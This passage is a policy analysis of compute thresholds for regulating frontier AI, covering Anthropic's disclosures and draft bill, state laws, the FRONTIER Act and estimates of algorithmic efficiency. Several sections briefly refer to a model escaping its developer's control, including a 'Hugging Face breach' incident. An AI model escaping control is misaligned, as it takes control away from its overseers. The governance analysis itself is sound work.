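McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counts. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a later clarification that the totals include post-training and reinforcement learning. That settles the largest question about the method, but others remain. If Anthropic left out the compute for private synthetic data or for earlier models whose weights it reused, both of which the EU counts, some of its models could have higher totals under EU rules than by its own count. It is also unclear whether the totals include the training of larger models used to train smaller ones, so a Claude model could be below 10^26 even if much of its ability came from a model trained above that threshold.

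No outsider has publicly verified the statement, although the European Commission may have received some of the real figures in notifications. Anthropic had reasons to publicise its low totals, because they support its case for a lower American threshold and its belief that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see the other companies' data. But he also said that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively, and that a threshold of 10^25 might affect it more than most developers. The claim seems credible as a rough description of most of Anthropic's models, but too vague to place any particular model above or below a threshold.

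McCandlish's statement led at least one outsider, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of frontier models, to revise his numbers. Nesov wrote under backslashN's post that he had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 series, assuming the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s working in an 8-bit format, but now thought 25,000 chips working in a 16-bit format were more likely. Half as many chips at half the speed gives about 7.5 × 10^25, which moves the models from well above the American threshold to below it. Nesov changed his assumptions to fit the statement, so his new estimate doesn't independently support McCandlish, but the revision does show how easily a careful estimate can be wrong by a factor of four.

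Four days before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed 10^25 threshold. He said it was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article gives no source for the figure.

Sacks's number is twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run, but it is still plausible. Epoch AI found that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the record would have grown from 5 × 10^26 in July 2025 to 2.5 × 10^27 a year later. The largest runs of 2026 could easily have passed 10^27 without anyone announcing it.

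Sacks and McCandlish may also have had different models in mind. McCandlish spoke of "most" Claude models, and Nesov pointed out that the company's larger Mythos and Fable models could still have used more than 10^26 operations. The statements conflict if Sacks meant that leading models generally need 10^27 operations, because by McCandlish's account some models reached the frontier with less than a tenth of that.

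### Forecasts for 2026 and 2028

In the spring of 2025, Kumar and Manning extrapolated existing trends in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* to forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold. They warned that a government that underestimated the number might have too few staff to enforce its rules.

Epoch AI projected the size of each year's largest training run from investment, computing speed per dollar and run length. It then assumed that the training compute of the year's other models would be distributed relative to the largest much as it had been since 2010, and counted how many models exceeded a given threshold.

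| Date | Source | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Known models, Epoch AI | 33 | 2, or 3 with Grok 4 |
| Start of 2026 | Forecast, Epoch AI | Not given | 10 |
| End of 2026 | Forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Start of 2027 | Forecast, Epoch AI | Not given | About 30 (10–80 across scenarios) |
| Start of 2028 | Forecast, Epoch AI | Not given | 80 |
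| End of 2028 | Forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecasts nearly agree for the end of 2026 but diverge after that. Epoch AI expects the number of models above 10^26 to reach 80 a year earlier than Kumar and Manning forecast.

The forecast for 10^25 looks reasonable so far. Epoch AI's count rose by nine between the end of 2024 and mid-2025. At that pace, it would reach about 60 at the end of 2026, below the median forecast but inside the range. The true number is probably higher, since the pace was expected to increase and some of the 22 doubtful models may belong on the list.

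Epoch AI expected ten models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, but outsiders can name only three. A gap of seven in under a year is large, since Epoch AI's two-year forecasts of the number of new models in a year were off by about five on average when it tested its method on past data. Part of the gap comes from missing information, as Epoch AI has not updated its list and companies publish fewer training details than they used to.

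But McCandlish's statement suggests that some of the gap is real. A forecaster who assumed that a company as large as Anthropic would train most of its 2026 models above 10^26 would have overcounted. Kumar and Manning's lower bound of 12 could still be right if OpenAI, Google, xAI and others have together released about nine models above that threshold since Grok 4, but nobody outside those companies can tell whether they have.

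Kumar and Manning also considered thresholds that move with the largest training run to date. These are attractive because they could limit the number of models covered. In Epoch AI's median scenario, 235 notable models exceed 10^26 by 2030, but only 11 of the models published that year are within a factor of ten of the largest run. However, a regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which has not been publicly known since Grok 4.

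### What each threshold catches and misses

The 10^25 threshold now covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI's list includes Inflection-2, Mistral Large and Saudi Aramco's Metabrain, all with totals close to 1 × 10^25 and far behind the leading systems of 2026. It also includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. These raise concerns about faked footage, but they fit poorly with duties that lawmakers designed largely to address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

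Some much more capable models, including DeepSeek V3, are below 10^25. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably below it too. In its search, Epoch AI found no biology, audio or game-playing model above 10^25.

The 10^26 threshold avoids most of the unnecessary coverage. Of the models with public estimates, only Grok 3 and Grok 4 clearly exceed it, and it is not obvious that these two most need attention. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that observers did not judge Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Grok 3 was almost two years old by the end of 2026, but it will count as a frontier model under California's SB 53 as long as the definition stays the same.

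Training compute also ranks models differently from tests of ability. According to IT之家's description of Kaplan's post, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, although GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. GPT-4o had nearly the same text-prediction loss as o3, which suggests that o3 began from a similar base. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 and that of GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. A threshold between the two would cover GPT-4.5 but could miss the higher-scoring o3, depending on how much compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning.

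If Anthropic's figures are right, several Claude models that were at the frontier when they came out fall below the 10^26 threshold, so SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to publish release reports for them. The company is still subject to the law's other duties if at least one of its models, such as a Mythos or Fable model, crossed the threshold. But a competitor that matched the smaller Claude models without ever training a model above the threshold would have no duties under SB 53.

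## The 2026 dispute over lowering the American line to 10^25

By the summer of 2026, three states had frontier-AI laws with a threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. Illinois then approved SB 315. Michigan and Massachusetts were considering similarly structured bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

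The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the recent state laws as sharing SB 53's definition of a frontier model. As in California, a developer's revenue affects only the heavier duties, which fall on a "large frontier developer".

The 10^26 threshold triggers different duties in each state. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's SB 53 usually allows 15 days. An early version of RAISE required outside evaluation of models, but the signed version does not. Illinois's SB 315 does, so it requires more of developers than the other two laws.

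### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

Anthropic proposed a threshold ten times lower in its Advanced AI Framework, which it wrote mainly with the federal government in mind. The duties would apply to a company that meets both of these conditions:

- it develops AI models that require more than 10^25 operations to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

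Such a company would have to test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. It would publish a safety plan, issue a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. The framework also lists ways a government agency could block dangerous models, but does not choose one.

These duties are stricter than SB 53's and start at a tenth of the compute, which seems to break Heim and Koessler's rule that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. Anthropic relies on the second condition to exempt small companies.

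The framework says its scope reflects Anthropic's "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". It includes no calculation that would favour 10^25 over, say, 3 × 10^25. A more concrete reason came in December, when McCandlish disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The framework anticipates that dangerous models may need less compute in future, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. It would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year.

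### Which firms and models it would cover

The framework names no companies, but Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 gives some candidates. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic itself almost certainly meet both conditions, since each spends far more than $1 billion a year on AI and has a model on the list, such as GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B or Grok 3. Inflection AI trained a model with about 10^25 operations but is probably too small. Saudi Aramco, whose Metabrain model is on the list, has enormous revenue, but only its AI income and AI research spending would count.

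Anthropic's rules would therefore not cover the retailer in the earlier example, which has the heavier duties under SB 53. They would cover a start-up that spent $2 billion of its investors' money on AI research, even if it had no customers.

Training DeepSeek V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, so the model would not bring its developer into scope however much that developer spent.

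The framework is less clear about a large company's smaller models. It defines a covered developer by operation count but never separately defines a "covered model". The risk reports must discuss every model the company offers to outsiders, so a small model distilled from a larger one would at least appear in them. A system card, a detailed report on one model, is due only when a covered model is materially more capable than the company's earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards.

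The framework copies SB 53's narrow definition of a loss of control, so it probably would not have required a report of the Hugging Face breach either.

### The draft bill of October

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill among members of Congress, and published the text. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, according to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. The framework's size conditions therefore probably carried over to the draft. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, is only weak evidence that the draft repeats them word for word, because it explains the bill's scope by citing the framework's conditions.

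Most of the criticism concerned what would happen above the threshold. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

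Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would not defer to the department or the independent evaluators. The evaluators could certify themselves. The June framework had warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the least demanding evaluator, and suggested ratings and random assignment to prevent it. Hashim also objects that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

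The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Some developers would therefore be less regulated than they are now, despite the lower threshold. If the draft includes the framework's size conditions, a laboratory with a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, $300 million in AI revenue and $800 million in yearly research spending would have no federal duties and would lose its main duties under SB 53.

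*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which Cimino said that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He did not propose changing the scope.

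### Sacks's objection and the size condition

David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, criticized the threshold the day after the leak. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes, he added that richer laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller firms and independent developers.

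The objection would be strong against a rule with only a compute threshold, such as the EU's, which uses the same number and has no size condition. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^25 run in 2024 at $7 million. If prices keep halving every two years, the same run will cost less than $1 million in 2030, which many start-ups could afford.

Anthropic's size condition, as written in the June framework, mostly answers the concern about start-ups. A developer has duties only if it meets both the compute and size conditions, so a company with $20 million in revenue and $100 million in research spending has none, however cheap a 10^25 run becomes. Sacks's point about cost is also much weaker, because a company that earns $500 million a year from AI can pay for a safety plan and an outside evaluator. The cost could still matter to a company just above the size threshold that competes with one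 fifty times its size.

But the word "eventually" has some support, because the framework does not define revenue derived from AI. As software companies add AI features to ordinary products, more of their sales could count, and a company with $600 million of such sales would need only one model above 10^25 to come into scope.

The other gap concerns fine-tuning. SB 53 counts the compute the company itself has used, while the framework covers companies that develop models "requiring" more than 10^25 operations. A software company that fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might meet that description after adding almost no compute of its own. A sentence in the bill counting only the developer's own compute would fix this. Even without that sentence, the rule would cover established software companies but not most start-ups, so "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration.

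### What each side stands to gain

Anthropic sells frontier models and would have to follow the rules it proposes. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). It became a public company in November. A single federal law would spare it from following several state laws. It also had reason to want judges to check the executive branch, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June.

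The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was more sympathetic. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" though weaker than the main House bill, and thought that someone who took safety seriously might still limit powers that a president could abuse.

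These interests explain the blocking and state-law provisions better than they explain the 10^25 threshold. Based on Anthropic's account of its training, the lower threshold would probably cover many of its recent models that fall below 10^26. The company could still benefit if the lower threshold imposed duties on competitors that now have none, or if it made the company look responsible to customers and lawmakers.

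Sacks also has a financial interest. He co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, and rules that raise start-ups' costs can reduce the value of such investments. He has as much reason to overstate the rule's reach as Anthropic has to understate it, though his argument may still be right.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main rival bill kept the threshold at 10^26. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the US House of Representatives (2026) in late July. It grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the much longer draft that they had released in June. That draft excluded developers below a certain revenue altogether. The July bill has no such exclusion, and instead divides developers into three tiers:

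| Tier | Conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly independent audit; report risks from internal use |
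| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over the past 36 months | Retain a government-licensed verifier that assesses its safety measures continuously |

The operation count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as in SB 53. The revenue figures cover three years and include affiliates, so a company with steady sales meets the middle tier's revenue condition with about $17 million a year. The spending condition will usually determine which companies are in that tier.

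The strictest continuing duties therefore depend on revenue and spending, but the strongest government power would apply to any frontier developer. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with the possibility of renewal. The developer could challenge the order, but the Secretary would not need a judge's permission to issue it.

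The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident also includes any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not it injures anyone. The definition would cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach if the model involved had taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. This restriction is odd because the bill directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it will cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which only Congress could do.

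The restriction addresses one fear of the bill's opponents. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes an early critic who conceded that the bill would not kill open-source AI but condemned it because the regulator could move the thresholds. Under the July text, a regulator could move them only to exempt more developers.

Like Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act would override the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The June draft would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the July version as overriding them permanently. If he is right, the states could not respond to a federal threshold that had become too high.

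### Regulating the firm or the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 proposal for the Carnegie Endowment that rules for frontier AI should apply to companies based on characteristics of the company, such as spending a certain amount each year on AI research or compute. They would keep some rules for particular models and uses, but regulators would look mainly at how a developer conducts its work.

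This approach avoids several problems with counting operations. A company that spends billions on AI has the staff and money to make dangerous systems even if none of its models crosses a fixed threshold. Regulators could examine its internal models and small models distilled from large ones, and they would not need to decide whether discarded synthetic data counts toward a model's compute total. Companies also already track their spending, although AI spending may be hard to separate from the rest.

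A spending rule could miss a small company that makes something dangerous. Renting the chips to train a biology model at the 2023 order's threshold costs roughly $70,000, too little for any plausible spending rule to catch the developer. A company's finances also don't show which of its models deserve attention, so regulators would still need tests or another filter to pick out models within the company.

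A money condition can also be badly designed. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require some companies to be able to shut down their models. Mowshowitz noticed that it measured a model's past revenue, so every new model would start outside the rule. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by applying its money condition to the whole company. But it counts security and evaluation as AI development spending, so a company near a boundary could move into a stricter tier by spending more on safety.

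Neither Anthropic's framework nor the FRONTIER Act goes as far as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. Both apply the financial conditions only to companies that have already crossed a compute threshold, so those conditions can only exempt companies from the rules. The table below applies each set of rules to six invented developers, assuming their yearly revenue and AI research spending have been steady for three years.

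| Developer | Largest model | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: $20 million revenue, $100 million AI spending | 2 × 10^25 | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| Software company: $600 million AI revenue, $200 million AI spending | 2 × 10^25 | No duties | Full duties | No duties |
| Efficient laboratory: $10 billion AI revenue, $5 billion AI spending | 8 × 10^25 | No duties | Full duties | No duties |
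| Research laboratory: no revenue, $2 billion AI spending | 2 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Full duties | Basic duties |
| Smaller laboratory: $300 million AI revenue, $800 million AI spending | 2 × 10^26 | Basic duties | No duties | Middle tier |
| Retailer: $1 billion sales, none from AI, $300 million AI spending | 2 × 10^26 | Heavier duties | No duties | Basic duties |

The best argument for 10^25 is the case of an efficient laboratory that would be one of the largest AI companies in the world but would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act, because its methods kept every model below 10^26. A 10^25 threshold would cover this laboratory, but so would Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, which does not use a compute threshold.

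Anthropic's framework would require nothing from the smaller laboratory, which trained a model with twice the compute that would trigger SB 53, because the framework applies a high financial threshold to every duty. Combining the two proposals would handle both cases better, by requiring basic reporting from every developer above 10^26 operations and imposing heavier duties on large companies from 10^25.

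People who agree about company size still disagree about other issues. Ramakrishnan called Anthropic's draft "astonishingly bad", according to Mowshowitz, even though the framework behind it uses research spending as one of its triggers.

### The bills in December 2026

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act had been in the House since July. Anthropic's text was still an early, private draft in November, according to Baker Botts, and Cimino had promised to revise it. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had also drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, as The News International reports in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

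Democrats' sweeping victories in the November midterm elections made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The victories may also make it harder to override state laws, because Democrats have resisted earlier attempts.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that went further than his company's draft. He called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and for evaluators to have the same access as employees. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. He also wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Under that plan, the California, New York and Illinois laws that use a 10^26 threshold could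 remain in force alongside a federal threshold of 10^25.

The government could stop a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safety. Since those limits would be based on capabilities, a count of training operations would at most determine which companies had to run the tests.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says a ban or a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

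The FRONTIER Act will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January 2027, and Obernolte and Trahan would then have to introduce it again.

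## How fast better algorithms make a fixed number obsolete

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute, which researchers call an improvement in algorithmic efficiency. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress in AI. The improvements include new model designs and new ways of adjusting the parameters, and most estimates also count better training data. A law counts operations the same way whatever the method. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is below the American threshold whether its developer used the methods of 2023 or those of 2026, although the newer model would be far more capable.

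Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If methods improve threefold a year, they improve ninefold in two years. With October 2023, when President Biden signed his executive order, as the reference date, a model trained two years later with 2 × 10^25 operations would have an effective compute of 1.8 × 10^26. It would be about as capable as a model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations in 2023, which would have been above the order's threshold.

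### The tenfold calculation

If efficiency improves g-fold a year, a fixed capability needs only 1/g^t of the original compute after t years. The time it takes for the requirement to fall to a tenth is therefore:

years = ln(10) ÷ ln(g)

The training compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, 1.3 years at sixfold, ten months at 16-fold and seven months at 60-fold. Published estimates include all four rates.

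The European and American thresholds also differ by a factor of ten. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^25 would keep covering new models with that ability for about two years at the slowest of these rates, but for only seven months at the fastest. A threshold of 10^26 would start to miss them almost at once.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

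An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that the number of operations needed to train a model to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That is about 1.7-fold a year, or tenfold in a little over four years.

Language models have improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses over 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of its training data. In the formula, each parameter and each token counts for more in later years, and the rate of that increase is the estimate of algorithmic progress. The compute needed for a fixed level of error halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval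 for the halving time ran from five to 14 months, so a tenfold fall could take from 17 months to almost four years.

This estimate covers only pre-training. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be much faster or as much as nine times slower.

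In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which measures progress by a capability score combining 38 benchmarks rather than by error in predicting text. To estimate the gain from compute alone, they compared models within three of Meta's Llama families, since the models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. On average, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 points. The most capable models of each period gained about 0.3 points a year beyond what their extra compute could explain. A developer would have needed about six times the compute to get the same improvement, so the paper's estimate of algorithmic progress is sixfold a year.

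The weak point is the first step, which relies on 12 models. The estimated improvement is four- or fivefold a year with the first two Llama families and twentyfold with Llama 3.1. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Allowing for statistical error as well, they give a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Its author, Scher, grouped models released between 2023 and 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold a year, rounded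 to 60 in the title, in an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data.

The individual lines ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest began with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a week later, reached the same level with far less compute. This was because xAI had used more compute than a more efficient developer would have needed, not because algorithms had improved that much in a week.

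Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the December 2025 paper, suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44-fold for the average, while the median was still 16-fold. Shah accepted that his suspicion was wrong. He still thought the method overestimates progress, because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks and newer models often use more inference compute, but he agreed that threefold is too low for matching an existing capability.

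DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, scored 66 on the index in September 2025. Scher and Shah made similar forecasts of the least compute needed to score 65 a year later. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10^23 operations, a twentyfold reduction, and Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction.

| Estimate | Models studied | Gain per year | Range | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
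| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | None listed | 4.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3× | 1.8× to 5× | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models scored on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | Best guess after reviewing other estimates | 10× | 2× to 50× | 1 year |
| Scher, median | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2× to 200× around a best guess of 20× | 10 months |
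| Scher, weighted average | As above | 60× | As above | 7 months |

The 60-fold rate cannot have held for long. If it had applied since October 2023, a capability that needed 10^26 operations then would have needed about 5 × 10^20 three years later, and a single A100 chip could perform that many in under three weeks. Scher's own trend line for the compute needed to train models at about GPT-4's level falls 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025, or about 150-fold in total. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that fall brings the requirement to about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, not far above the figure the European Commission uses to recognise an ordinary general-purpose model.

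Even the threefold rate is fast compared with lawmaking. Negotiators agreed on the EU AI Act in December 2023, and the Commission's power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026. At threefold a year, methods would have improved about 19-fold between those dates.

### Why catching up is faster than leading

Scher's estimates are of catching up, or how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after some developer has reached it. Progress at the frontier is instead how much more capable the best models become through better methods alone, with compute held constant. Measuring it requires a guess about something that never happened, such as how good a much larger model would have been with the methods of 2012.

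Followers can train on the outputs of the model they are trying to match, whereas the leader has no stronger model to learn from. They also know that the goal is achievable, and often roughly how to reach it, because methods spread through publications and staff who change jobs. The leader may also have used more compute than necessary to reach a capability first, as with Grok 3. The next, more efficient model then looks like rapid progress even if its developer had the better methods all along.

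Which rate a regulator should use depends on the threshold's purpose. If the purpose is to test the first model that might have a dangerous ability, the regulator needs the frontier rate, which determines how much compute leading developers will need for new abilities. If the purpose is to oversee every developer whose models have that ability, the regulator needs the faster catch-up rate, which determines how soon developers can reach the ability with less compute than the threshold.

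### Post-training, distillation and inference

Pre-training compute is also a poor measure of capability when much of the capability comes from other sources, such as reinforcement learning after pre-training. Developers used this method to train early reasoning models to work through problems step by step, and these models scored as well on science and mathematics tests as older models with roughly ten times the training compute, according to estimates collected by Epoch AI. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations and uses another 5 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning. On such tests, the model would perform about as well as an older model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but a regulator who counted both stages would find only 5.5 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold.

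This gap may narrow as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, because that will raise the totals under laws that count it. Scher assumed that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most models released up to 2025, but Grok 4 was already an exception.

Distillation can save more compute than any single change in model design. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model it learned from with 3% of the training compute. Some of the saving is an accounting effect, because the smaller model's total leaves out the larger model's operations. Including them would be fairer in principle, but if a hundred companies distilled the same model, each would have to count that model's full compute, even if it had made only a small specialised tool.

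Distillation does little to help a developer surpass the model it learns from, so a compute threshold can still catch the original model, though not the copies. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that distilling a model to stay under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP may not keep it out of the systemic-risk class, because a model can also be placed in that class on other grounds.

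Inference compute is harder to deal with. A user can have a finished model reason for longer, produce many answers and keep the best, search for documents, or read whole books along with the question. This can make the model more useful, including for harmful purposes, without adding to its training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes work by Pistillo and Villalobos that treats this as a loophole in training-compute rules.

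A threshold could not easily count inference compute as well as training compute, because a model has no single inference total. Users decide how much to use each time they run the model, after the developer has had to decide whether the law applies. A regulator could instead cap the compute a developer offers per request, or test the model with the most inference compute available, but neither measure would limit someone running a downloaded model on private hardware.

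Scher and Shah disagree about how much the cost of inference matters. Scher argues that it is usually too low to stop a criminal, citing a study in which a language model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replies that models are still far from catastrophically dangerous, and that cost does matter for tasks at the edge of their abilities. Any protection that cost provides is temporary, because the price of a given level of benchmark performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year, according to research Scher cites.

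### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

The best-known critique of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who ran a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and the existing thresholds shortsighted. Cohere, which develops its own models and so had a stake in the rules, turned the essay into a primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

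Her first argument is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than a Llama 3 model with eight billion. This evidence is limited because it compares numbers of parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of data can take as many operations to train as a much larger one. Developers may also have trained on the leaderboard's questions. Still, the trend agrees with the efficiency estimates.

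Hooker also argues that nobody can forecast which abilities appear at which scale. Scaling laws predict a model's loss rather than its abilities, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while others have improved erratically. She concludes that no scientific evidence favours 10^25 or 10^26 over a smaller or larger number, and the officials who announced the American threshold had not claimed to have such evidence.

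She also objects that counting operations ignores safety training, so two models trained with the same compute get the same treatment even if only one has had it. Several small models working together can do more than any of them alone, and none of the thresholds she examined specified whether to add up their compute. She thinks the threshold of 10^23 operations for biology was probably too low, because the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without seeming more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training mix.

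Heim and Koessler, who want compute used only as a first filter, replied that her essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They also distinguish better algorithms from evasion, because a developer cannot simply choose to be more efficient. The threshold therefore loses accuracy gradually, and regulators have time to adjust it.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published after the veto of California's SB 1047, also defended thresholds as a way to choose which models to test, because testing every model would be expensive and mostly pointless. It proposed setting the threshold between GPT-4 and its expected successor, testing every model that crossed it, and raising it if the tests found nothing dangerous.

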